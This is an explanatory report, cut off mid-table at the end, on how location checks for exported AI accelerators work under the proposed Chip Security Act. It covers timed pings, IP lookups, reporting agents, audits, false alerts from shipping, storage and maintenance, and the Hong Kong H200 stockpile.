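# Data-center operations that make lawful AI chips look moved or missing

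## How chip locations are checked and what sets off an alert

Location verification for AI chips means checking, after a sale, that an exported chip is still where its owner reported it to be. The chips are accelerators, which are data-center processors for AI work, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Each has a serial number and often a built-in cryptographic identity. US lawmakers want to make these checks routine to catch smugglers. But a chip can also fail a check when its lawful owner knows exactly where it is, because it is on a truck, in a repair depot, halfway through a software reinstall or on a network with no outside connection.

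The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries since 2022. Kondi (2026) explains in *Covert Compute*, written for the research group C4ADS, that modern AI runs on these chips and that states want to keep a lead in them for geopolitical and technological advantage. Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place or user that export law does not allow. Kondi traced several likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

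Nobody knows how many chips are diverted. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate, with wide uncertainty, that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed just over ten schemes, which is only a minimum. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that the supply chain is part of the cause, because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on December 3, 2026 that computers containing the company's chips are reaching China illegally.

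Three legal terms from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 recur in the proposals:

- Export: sending an item out of the United States.
- Reexport: sending it from one foreign country to another.
- In-country transfer: a change in the item's end user or end use within the same foreign country.

A location check measures only where chips are, but export law also depends on who uses them. If a cloud company in Malaysia sells a rack of chips to another company in the same hall, the sale counts as an in-country transfer even though the rack doesn't move. Conversely, a company that moves its own chips across town for the same use ordinarily makes no export, reexport or transfer, even though the chips are no longer at the address on file.

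### Where a location record comes from

A chip's location record lists where the chip should be, and where and when somebody last confirmed its location. BIS currently has little information to put in these records. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export. The bureau relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips and occasional checks overseas. Researchers have proposed better methods, including several in Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that governments could put in place in roughly a year. Five sources of information matter for what follows, and they fail in different ways.

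#### A timed ping

Ping-based location verification uses a landmark server, a trusted machine at a known place. It works like this:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock, checks the signature against the key on record, and converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

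The random number prevents anyone from preparing an answer in advance, and the signature ties the answer to one particular chip. The distance comes from the speed of light. In glass fiber, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. If T is the round-trip time in milliseconds, the signal spent at most half of T on the way out, so

maximum distance = 200 km × T ÷ 2.

A reply after 10 ms means the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark server, and a reply after 1 ms means it is within 100 km. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of chip location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. At the same ratio, a 32 km radius requires a round trip of about a third of a millisecond, so the landmark server must be very close to the chip, with hardly any delay in the equipment between them.

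Real replies take longer than the theoretical minimum, which makes the computed radius larger. Suppose a chip is 300 km from the server in a straight line. A signal through a perfectly straight cable would need at least 3 ms for the round trip. The actual cable follows roads and coastlines and is 450 km long, which raises the time to 4.5 ms, and routers and the signing step add another 1.5 ms. The server measures 6 ms and computes a radius of 600 km. If network congestion then delays the reply to 26 ms, the radius grows to 2,600 km, but the chip is still inside it.

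Any network problem adds delay, which can only widen the circle where the chip could be. A smuggler can slow a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. This is the main reason *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), rates delay-based methods as harder to fake than satellite positioning, though much less precise. The guarantee holds only if the secret key stays inside the chip and the calculation assumes the fastest possible signal speed. Anyone who copied the key could answer from a machine next to the landmark server. Radio links and some newer hollow fibers carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would take a 10 ms round trip to mean that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server, rather than 1,000 km.

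Suppose a chip and a landmark server are both in Singapore, about 2,600 km from Hong Kong. If the chip's reply takes 2 ms, the chip must be within 200 km of the server, which rules out Hong Kong. If the reply takes 30 ms, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, so Hong Kong is possible. The slow reply doesn't show that the chip is in Hong Kong, so the correct entry in the record is "not confirmed".

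A ping system can place a chip somewhere else only if the chip replies quickly to another landmark server. If a chip recorded in Singapore answers a server in Tokyo within 2 ms, it is within 200 km of Tokyo. Congestion cannot produce that result, so either the chip has moved or somebody recorded the wrong site. This guarantee holds for systems that use delay to set an upper limit on distance. It does not hold for software that estimates distance from delay, because congestion increases the estimate and can put the chip on the wrong side of a border.

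#### An IP-address lookup

Every machine on the internet sends traffic from an IP address, and commercial databases list a location for each block of addresses. These databases are based on registration records, network measurements and information from the address owners. A service that receives a message about a chip can look up the sender's address and enter the listed city in the chip's record.

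The lookup returns the location listed for the address, which may not be where the machine is. A company with chips in Warsaw may route all its outgoing traffic through a gateway in Frankfurt, and the lookup will then return Frankfurt for every chip. If a company buys a block of addresses from a firm abroad, the addresses stay listed abroad until the compilers correct them. In both cases, the check returns a specific but wrong location even though nothing has malfunctioned.

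#### A reporting agent and a typed label

A reporting agent is software on the host computer that sends data about its chips to an outside service. It can read a serial number or firmware version from the hardware, but not the name of the site. Unless the service adds a ping or an IP lookup, the recorded site is whatever label an operator typed during setup. If technicians move the server and nobody edits the label, the record keeps showing the old site with a current date. The agent also needs a working network route and valid credentials, which a reinstall can wipe.

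Nvidia's agent is part of its Fleet Intelligence service. The company announced the service in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor chip performance across data centers, and the data could indicate which country the chips were in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software. Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia gave no start date. Smaller operators therefore have to consider reporting agents whatever Congress does.

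#### On-site audits and written attestations

In an on-site audit, an inspector visits the approved address and checks the chips' serial numbers against a list. This is the strongest evidence of where the chips were that day, but it doesn't show where they are a week later. The inspector will find a chip missing if it is away for repair, and an unlisted chip in place if a technician has fitted a replacement since the list was last updated.

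Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, which leaves an operator time to move incriminating hardware before the inspector arrives. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the objection does not require any. Surprise visits would, however, give honest operators no chance to explain beforehand what is out for repair.

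A written attestation is a company's signed statement that its chips are accounted for. No outsider checks the chips, so the statement is only as reliable as the company's own inventory. Engineers also use "attestation" for a cryptographic test of a chip, which is called an "integrity check" below.

| Source | What a good result establishes | What ordinary trouble looks like | Can trouble name a false place? |
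|---|---|---|---|
| Timed ping | The chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Not confirmed | No, if delay serves as an upper limit |
| IP-address lookup | The listed place of the network address | A definite but wrong city | Yes |
| Reporting agent with typed label | The host is running and connected; the site is the operator's word | Silence, or an outdated label | Yes |
| On-site audit | These serial numbers were here on this day | Missing or unlisted chips | Only through clerical error |
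| Written attestation | The company vouches for its inventory | A late statement or a wrong count | Yes, if the inventory is wrong |

### The four anomalies

Checks of these kinds can produce four sorts of anomaly:

- Silent chip: a chip that has not reported when it was due to. A chip whose replies arrive too slowly to confirm its place belongs here too, because the record looks the same: no fresh confirmation.
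- Wrong-place alert: the chip appears somewhere other than its recorded site. A real move can cause it, and so can a stale IP listing, a mistyped label or a record that nobody updated.
- Identity mismatch: the chip that answers is not the one on record for that site or slot. This is what an inspector or a reporting agent finds after a technician swaps a faulty board and leaves the old serial number on file.
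- Failed integrity check: the chip does not pass a cryptographic test that it is genuine and runs approved firmware.

The integrity check, which engineers call remote attestation, works like the ping but is not timed. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip returns it signed, together with digital fingerprints of the firmware it is running. The verifier traces the signing key back to the manufacturer and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved values. A tampered chip should fail, but so will an untampered chip if its firmware is newer than the list or if the verifier cannot reach or no longer accepts its certificate. The check does not measure location, but location checking uses it to show that the signed replies come from the expected hardware.

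Whether a chip counts as silent depends on how often it must report. If every chip must report daily, a chip in a crate is silent from the second day. Newsroom America describes the ping option in the bill before Congress as requiring a GPU to signal its location when it comes online. If a rule required only that, a chip without power would have no report due and could not be late. But a regulator would then learn nothing about chips that somebody unplugged and took away until they came back online within reach of a landmark server.

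Most designs would also need a grace period, the time a chip may stay unconfirmed before an alert goes out. If a chip is away for D days and the grace period is G days, an alert goes out only if D exceeds G, and it stays open for about D − G days. For example, with a seven-day grace period, a weekend network failure triggers no alert, while a 30-day absence for repair leaves an alert open for 23 days. A longer grace period suppresses more false alerts but gives a smuggler the same number of extra days before an alert. It also doesn't prevent alerts for the other anomalies, since a wrong city or serial number is wrong from the first report.

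### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the bill most likely to turn these checks into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Representative Huizenga (2026) offered a later version as an addition to the House's annual defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a draft dated June 28. The details here follow that draft, and the final wording may differ.

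Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether somebody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern, which means a country under a US arms embargo or any other that the Secretary names. The draft permits:

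- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic written attestations by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary finds reliable;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms, or combinations, that can show with significant confidence that no diversion has taken place.

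The list does not include IP lookups or typed labels by name. They could qualify only under the last item, and they would have trouble meeting the standard of "significant confidence" without firmer evidence, because they can easily give a false city.

To use written attestation, the US company must certify that it keeps continuous and secure control over the operation, repair and disposal of its chips, with repairs done by the company or under its direct supervision. A hyperscaler (a company running very large fleets of its own, such as Microsoft or Google) is well placed to meet that condition. A foreign university or GPU cloud would first have to persuade the Secretary that it is reliable. The Secretary may also set different mechanisms for different regions and parties, so two operators with the same hardware and maintenance habits could face very different chances of an alert if, for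 example, one signs a statement at intervals while the other answers pings.

The bill covers chips designed or marketed for data centers, but not ordinary central processors or network-switch chips. It does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence or physical changes to hardware for location checks. Its requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States, so an operator whose engineers often reinstall or swap hardware could trigger alerts at its data centers in Ireland but not at those in Texas.

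The reporting provision matters most to lawful operators. The final rule may require companies to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Under that wording, a chip that does not respond for long enough is reportable even if there is no evidence that it moved and nobody suspects anything. The Secretary may also keep a central record of each chip's location and current end user, and may require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information.

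Commerce would still have much to decide. It would have 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose, 270 days to publish draft regulations and a year to issue the final rule. Rehman quotes the March version as requiring verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June draft replaces that phrase with "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in the department's own report, which gives the officials who write the report more control over the outcome.

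The Chip Security Act has advanced quickly since the summer. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a July move to add three China-focused export measures to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, after a spy scandal that led to allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time on December 3. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, describes Scott's approval as the last one the sponsors needed to attach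 three bills, including the Chip Security Act, and expected the full defense package as early as that week. As of December 4, the agreed text was still to come, and the Chip Security Act was close to passage but not yet law.

### CSET's comparison of methods

In October 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published a comparison of the available methods, which Tavenner summarizes. They sorted the methods into five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, timed pings and "topology-based" methods, which estimate a chip's location from the networks it connects to. An IP lookup fits the topology-based description, and a reporting agent with a typed label looks most like an inventory management tool.

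CSET assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The researchers recommend that BIS start by accepting any method that meets all four criteria. That is stricter than the June draft, under which an inventory or a trusted company's signature may be enough.

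To choose between pings and physical inspections, the two methods that passed, the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections found no more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. A result that consistent is good evidence on cost, at least within the range of assumptions the team used. Feldgoise still says pings have serious limitations and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on a suspicious result.

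The number of diverted chips found per dollar measures a location check's successes, but an operator with thousands of lawful chips worries about how many of them will fail the check. Network congestion cannot make a ping place a chip in the wrong city. But pings only work if the chip has power and a working network path to a landmark server, and much routine data-center work interrupts one or the other. An inspector, by contrast, can read the serial number of a chip that is switched off.

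### The false-positive objection

The chip industry has opposed the bill on grounds of feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as Newsroom America reports. For companies that run data centers, the practical objection is that tracking would produce a large number of false alerts, and staff would spend their days proving that chips in crates and repair depots were still in lawful hands.

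The strength of the objection depends on the share of lawful chips that fail their checks at any given moment. Suppose, for illustration, that smugglers have diverted 500 chips from a fleet of 100,000, and that all 500 fail.

| Share of lawful chips failing (assumed) | False alerts | Real alerts | Real alerts as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 100 | 500 | 83% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 500 | 33% |
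| 5% | about 5,000 | 500 | 9% |

If a tenth of a percent of lawful chips trigger false alerts, an investigator who opens a random alert will usually find a smuggled chip, but at 5 percent, ten out of eleven inquiries lead to a lawful owner. If diversion is rarer than assumed here, or if smugglers manage to fake some replies, a larger share of alerts will be false. The table overstates the work in one respect, because false alerts tend to come in batches. When an operator shuts down a hall of 5,000 accelerators, they all go silent, and a single explanation covers them all.

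Supporters reply that an alert is only a lead, so location checks need only tell a small agency where to look first, not prove smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that verification would let BIS focus its limited resources and allow American companies to export more chips, since the alternative is a broad restriction on everyone. CSET's researchers count leads among the main benefits, along with the extra cost to smugglers of evading the checks. On feasibility, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the safeguards, though they never put it in writing.

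Foster's account helps answer whether engineers can build the check, but not how many lawful chips would fail it. Scarce resources can be an argument for or against the check. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as extremely constrained, and an agency in that position gains a great deal from a short list of good leads but very little from a long list of poor ones. The dispute therefore depends mostly on how often lawful chips go unconfirmed and how many of those cases operators could explain beforehand.

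Critics often raise a separate objection alongside this one. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context, because a GPU in Singapore could be serving a US company or an intermediary with ties to China. The second case would be a false negative, since the chip is in a permitted place but has a forbidden user. Reducing false alerts would not fix this problem, because even a perfectly accurate location check would miss it.

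## Shipment across borders and storage before installation

New chips would be among the first lawful chips to fail a location check. After leaving the factory, an accelerator may run for a few days in a country where it won't stay, then sit in a box for weeks or months. If reporting is required from export onward, the chip is overdue the whole time it is boxed. If reporting is required only once the chip comes online at its destination, a chip that never arrives triggers no alert, even though smugglers have some of their best opportunities in transit.

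### From the chip factory to the first power-on

US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them. Feldgoise told Tavenner that this makes it much harder for US law enforcement to notice a diversion or step in. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces most of Nvidia's AI processors and packages them in Taiwan, mounting each processor beside stacks of memory. Contract manufacturers then build the boards and servers, usually in Taiwan, Mexico or the United States. They run each finished server under load to find faulty parts before shipping it.

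In this example, a small cloud company in Johor, Malaysia, buys an eight-GPU server through a reseller in Singapore. Companies rarely publish how long each stage takes, so the times below are assumptions. Day 0 is the day the factory test ends.

| Stage | Place | Days | Powered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip packaging, then board and server assembly | Taiwan | −60 to −7 | Briefly, on test equipment |
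| Factory test of the whole server | Taiwan | −7 to 0 | Yes |
| Air freight and Singapore customs | In transit | 0 to 7 | No |
| Distributor's and reseller's warehouses | Singapore | 7 to 28 | No |
| Truck and Malaysian customs | In transit | 28 to 30 | No |
| Storage on site, waiting for electricity | Johor | 30 to 72 | No |
| Installation and first power-on | Johor | 72 to 75 | At the end |

The server does not report for 75 days. With a seven-day grace period, an alert would stay open for 68 of those days, even though every company involved did what it promised. Sea freight to Europe could add a month or more, and customs questions about the paperwork could add another week or two.

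The invoice for this order lists Singapore, but the server only passes through there. Nvidia has disclosed in its financial filings that products it bills to Singapore almost always go elsewhere. A regulator who filled in location records from invoices would start with the wrong country for many lawful chips.

### Reports from factories and test laboratories

The Johor server may send its first report from Taiwan. If the assembler tests servers on an isolated network, no message gets out. If the test network is connected to the internet, the location system receives a valid reply from Taiwan for a chip whose record lists Malaysia, then receives nothing more for 75 days. An investigator who saw only those two facts could reasonably suspect that someone had intercepted the chip.

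Some proposed checks would make such reports more likely. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus describes authenticated network timing as a possible part of a chip's boot process. A check like this would run whenever a factory technician restarted the server and couldn't run while the server was in a crate.

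The United States allows approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia accelerator. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires an independent laboratory to check every such shipment in the United States before export. The laboratory may test a representative sample from each batch, so a crate bound for Hong Kong can contain a few chips that recently ran in a US laboratory and many that have been off since they left the factory. Chips with the same owner and destination would then have different histories on file.

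The draft Chip Security Act does not apply to chips inside the United States, so a system built on it could discard the laboratory's readings. The system would still need a rule for servers tested in Taiwan or Mexico. The simplest rule is to label any reading taken before shipment as a factory test and never compare its location with the destination.

Factory tests can also produce an identity mismatch. Suppose a board fails on the last day and a technician replaces it after the office has sent the buyer a list of serial numbers. The first report from the buyer's site will then come from a chip that isn't on the list.

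### Orders that change destination before installation

An order's destination can change after the seller has recorded it. The buyer may send the racks to another site that has power because its own building is late, or a customer may cancel and the distributor may sell the servers to someone else. When the chips come online, their first location report triggers a wrong-place alert, which is accurate because the chips are at a site that isn't on record.

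If the buyer uses the chips at another of its own sites in the same country for the same purpose, usually only the address on record has to change. Selling the chips to another company or shipping them to another country may require a license.

It is nearly impossible for a Chinese buyer of H200s to redirect them to another site. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews such sales case by case only when the chips leave the United States for an end user in China or Macau. It presumes denial for reexporting the chips or transferring them within China, and for selling them to a Chinese-headquartered company's site elsewhere. A Chinese company whose Shanghai building is behind schedule could not simply send its H200s to its data center in Malaysia.

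Smugglers also redirect orders, so a redirected shipment is harder to excuse than crated chips that don't respond. Semiconductor Engineering cites IAPS reporting that chips diverted from Malaysia and Singapore ended up with start-ups in China. A lawful company can change the record before the truck leaves. If the correction arrives only after an alert, an investigator has good reason to ask for the sales contract and delivery papers.

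### Why delivered chips wait for power

In November 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast with Sam Altman of OpenAI that Microsoft's bottleneck was power. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* reports him as saying that Microsoft had chips it could not plug in. In the longer quotation in Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he speaks conditionally, saying that a company may end up with such chips if it can't finish buildings fast enough near a power supply. But he went on to say "that is my problem today", so TechRadar's reading is fair.

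He didn't say how many chips were waiting, where they were or for how long. He said the shortage was of "warm shells", meaning data-center buildings that are ready for hardware and have access to electricity. Fortune (2024) had already quoted him in December 2024 saying that Microsoft was short of power and no longer short of chips. The remarks show that one of the best-funded buyers in the world had this trouble for about a year, but they aren't enough to estimate how many chips were waiting.

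Power is only one of several things a delivered server may lack:

- Electricity. The utility has not finished the connection, or the site has used up its allowance.
- A building. Construction is late, and the owner has already accepted the hardware.
- Cooling. Many current AI racks need liquid cooling, and technicians cannot safely run them until the pumps and pipes work.
- Network parts. Thousands of accelerators need switches and optical cables before they can work on one job.
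- Permission. A government has not approved the import.

A chip can sometimes still respond when network parts are missing. Meta's *The Need for Speed* (2025) reports that the company's first large GPU training servers were of little use to its product teams until engineers had installed enough networking, storage and data services. Before then, a technician could have switched those servers on and connected them to the management network, where they could have answered a ping, unlike servers without electricity or cooling.

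Expected price increases can also lead buyers to accept hardware early. TNW (2026) reports that Nvidia has told customers to expect server prices to rise by more than 15% from early 2027. It also describes planned European sites for at least 100,000 advanced chips each, with the first to open by mid-2028. Anyone who bought servers for such a site before the increase could have them in storage for more than a year. Most buyers probably wouldn't store them that long, because the hardware becomes outdated quickly. Meta found that significantly different generations were arriving every nine to twelve months.

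### The Hong Kong stockpile

The largest reported case of chips waiting before use is in Hong Kong. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter put the number at about 600,000 H200s. Their figure appears in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story that Crawford's *Where Are the Chips Now?* (2026) dates to November 5. Nvidia, the Hong Kong government and the Chinese ministries that Reuters approached did not respond to its questions.

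Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported a similar figure earlier, on August 19. Citing the Financial Times, it said Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers. The article doesn't say the chips were in Hong Kong, and the two counts may or may not cover the same hardware.

#### Whether the chips are there lawfully

US licensing rules treat a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse as already in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) removed Hong Kong's separate entry from its country chart and applied the license requirements for China instead. An H200 therefore needs a US license to be there.

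The United States has issued many export licenses for AI chips. MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reported in May that U.S. officials had cleared sales to more than 10 Chinese companies. According to Crawford, a House committee's records show approvals for 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. Approved sales are large enough to account for the whole stockpile, but this doesn't prove that the stockpile came from them.

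An H200 is lawfully in Hong Kong under US rules if it left the United States under a valid license that covers its current holder and location. Beijing's delay does not change that. A different policy applies if the exporter sent the same chip straight from Taiwan or Singapore. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that exports from abroad still face a presumption of denial. Reuters did not report who owns the chips or which licenses cover them. Without that information, nobody can call the whole stockpile lawful, but its existence is not evidence of smuggling.

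The delay is on the Chinese side. Tom's Hardware reports that China's National Development and Reform Commission must approve every purchase. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, but Beijing had not allowed large-scale imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that most of each company's US allowance, up to 100,000 chips, must stay outside the mainland.

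Chinese regulators have told companies they may use the chips in Hong Kong, according to Now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, but the city is short of data-center space and there are worries about its power supply. An H200 in its usual server module draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need roughly 420 megawatts, before counting cooling or other equipment.

#### How long they have been there

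*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on July 14, 2026, that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. If Kessler's count was complete, nearly all of the stockpile arrived later and had been in Hong Kong for less than 114 days when Reuters published its story. If the stockpile includes the 500,000 chips that Nvidia held in August, those chips had been finished for at least 78 days by then. Both bounds come from press reports, and the wait has continued since.

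#### What a location system would make of them

If the chips had been due to report, the stockpile would have produced about 600,000 silent-chip alerts, more than the estimated number of advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 combined. A few explanations from the warehouses might clear most of the alerts, because the chips are all waiting for the same reason.

Correct records could still cause alerts. China is under a US arms embargo, so any check that located a chip there would place it in a destination of concern, even if the chip's license allowed it to be there. V. Alexander's *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* explains that export filings must still carry the country code "HK", although the licensing rules treat Hong Kong as China. Software that compared a filing with a license could therefore report a mismatch for a chip that had gone to the correct destination.

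Switching the chips on to check their location would help less in Hong Kong than in most places. Shenzhen, on the mainland, begins at Hong Kong's northern boundary, and CSET puts the best accuracy of location checks at about 32 km. A chip could move from a warehouse in northern Hong Kong into Shenzhen and stay within that margin. Buyers have a strong motive to try. AsiaOne reports that mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-card H200 server in late October, about three times the price a year earlier, and that small quantities of chips had entered the mainland by indirect routes.

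### How long chips wait between shipment and first use

Published figures on how quickly a company adopts a new type of hardware are a poor guide to how long an individual server waits before it runs. Meta's first servers with Nvidia's A100 entered production about 20 months after the chip became generally available. The company cut that delay to four months for the H100 and to one month for a chip of its own design. Each period begins when the supplier made the chip available and covers design, testing and software for a whole platform. A server delivered a year later could be running within a week, or could wait longer than any of these periods for a building.

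Meta's engineers sometimes had a sample installed and running real workloads within hours of receiving it. Since installation can be this quick, most of a long wait must come from shipping, time in resellers' stock and waiting for sites to be finished.

The following estimates are assumptions informed by that evidence. They start at the end of the factory test and apply to a site that is ready.

| | Hyperscaler buying directly | Smaller operator buying through resellers |
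|---|---|---|
| Freight and customs | 1–2 weeks | 1–3 weeks |
| Distributor's and reseller's stock | None | 1–6 weeks |
| Receiving and installation | 1–4 weeks | 2–6 weeks |
| Total | 2–6 weeks | 4–15 weeks |

A late building or power connection could add months to the times in either column. Hyperscalers can often send the hardware to another of their sites, which shortens the time the chips are offline but may trigger an alert that they are in the wrong place. A university with one machine room usually has to wait until the building and power are ready.

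The number of chips waiting at any moment follows from the delivery rate:

chips waiting = chips delivered per month × average wait in months.

Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is deploying 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over eight quarters, or about 83,000 a month. If each chip spends two weeks in transit or storage, about 38,000 are there at any time. The number rises to about 83,000 for a one-month wait and 250,000 for three months. The Chip Security Act would cover only the chips outside the United States, and Nvidia did not say what share that is.

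Suppose an operator with a smaller fleet of 100,000 running accelerators receives another 100,000 evenly over a year, and each waits six weeks before installation. About 11,500 chips will be in boxes at any time, which is 10% of the operator's chips early in the year and 6% at the end. Both shares exceed the 5% used in the earlier illustration, where ten out of eleven alerts led to a lawful owner. For a fast-growing company, deliveries alone could make silent-chip alerts nearly useless if reports were due from the day of export.

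### What a record would need

A chip can't report while it is in a box, so someone has to report for it. A record of four events would cover the period before first use. The deadlines here are only examples.

| Event | Who enters it | What it contains | Next deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped | The seller | Serial numbers, buyer, destination, any license | Delivery within 30 days |
| Received | Whoever takes delivery | Serial numbers checked against the seller's list, address | Installed, stored or sent on within 14 days |
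| Stored | Whoever holds the boxes | Address, reason for the wait, expected power-on date | Renewal every 90 days |
| Installed | The operator | Site, plus the chip's first signed reply from there | Ordinary reporting begins |

The Johor server would not trigger an alert under this scheme. The assembler ships it, the distributor receives it within the week, and the two warehouses in Singapore record it as stored. It goes through the same steps again on its way to Malaysia, where the cloud company attributes the delay to a late power connection. Reports are due only from day 75. If the reseller sold the server to somebody else and it never reached Johor, the missing "received" entry would trigger an alert within 30 days of the server leaving Singapore, even though nobody had ever switched it on at a customer's site. Spare boards for repairs could stay in the "stored" state for much longer.

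Infineon, a German chipmaker, already uses a cryptographic handover for its own chips. Erik Wood of Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering that the company installs a key at the factory. To take control of the chip's security, a customer must get a certificate online, and the process checks the chip's memory for anything that shouldn't be there. Infineon had considered doing the final programming and testing in secure rooms instead, but that would have raised the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5.

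The method would suit AI accelerators better at installation than at delivery, because the chip needs power and a network connection to take part. A technician can put a microcontroller in a small test fixture, but a liquid-cooled rack on a loading dock can't be powered on until its building is ready, so someone would still have to scan the rack to record it as received.

That leaves an obvious opening for fraud. The first three entries are only statements by the companies that hold the chips, and a dishonest reseller could record a pallet as stored after selling its contents. Inspectors could test such claims without counting everything. Suppose an inspector opens 100 boxes chosen at random from a large warehouse. If a share p of the boxes no longer contains the right chips, the chance of finding at least one is

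1 − (1 − p)^100.

If 5% of the chips are missing, the inspector has a better than 99% chance of detecting the loss. If 1% are missing, the chance is about 63%, and a second visit with a fresh sample raises it to about 87%. The inspector has to open the boxes and read the serial numbers on the hardware, because a smuggler can take the chips and leave the labels behind.

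## Reimaging, driver rollbacks and scheduled maintenance

After a chip first reports from its new site, its owner will interrupt it many times without moving it. Technicians reinstall the host computer's operating system, change the driver (the software through which the operating system controls the chip) and update the firmware (the low-level software on the hardware itself). This work may cause the chip to stop reporting, lose the site on its record or fail its integrity check.

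Nvidia plans to require its Fleet Intelligence service at GPU clouds outside the United States. The service, whose manuals are public, is a practical example of how reimaging, driver rollbacks and scheduled maintenance can make lawful chips look moved or missing.

### How a host joins Fleet Intelligence

AI servers commonly hold eight accelerators, so one reporting agent usually covers eight chips. When it announced the service, Nvidia said its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology. A chip's record therefore depends on software that the customer installs and can remove.

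Nvidia's *Inventory* and Nvidia's *Usage*, two chapters of the documentation, give the steps for adding a host:

1. The operator creates an enrollment token, which works like a password for adding hosts, and chooses how long it stays valid. The website displays it only once.
2. A technician installs the agent and runs an enrollment command that includes the token. The command can also include a "compute zone", which serves as the site label.
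3. The agent checks that the host has a supported GPU, a recent enough driver and the right monitoring software.
4. The agent exchanges the token for a credential. It stores the credential in a database on the host, together with the service's network addresses and the site label.
5. The host appears in the operator's inventory within about one to five minutes.

Nvidia's older *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines a compute zone as a group of machines in similar locations, such as a data center, a state or a country. At that time, operators could assign hosts to zones on the website. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, this changed in versions 1.4.1 and 1.4.2, and now only the agent can supply a host's zone label. If it doesn't, the host appears as "Unassigned".

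The agent works to a schedule, with these defaults in Nvidia's *Configuration*:

| What the agent does | Default interval |
|---|---|
| Sends health data | 1 minute |
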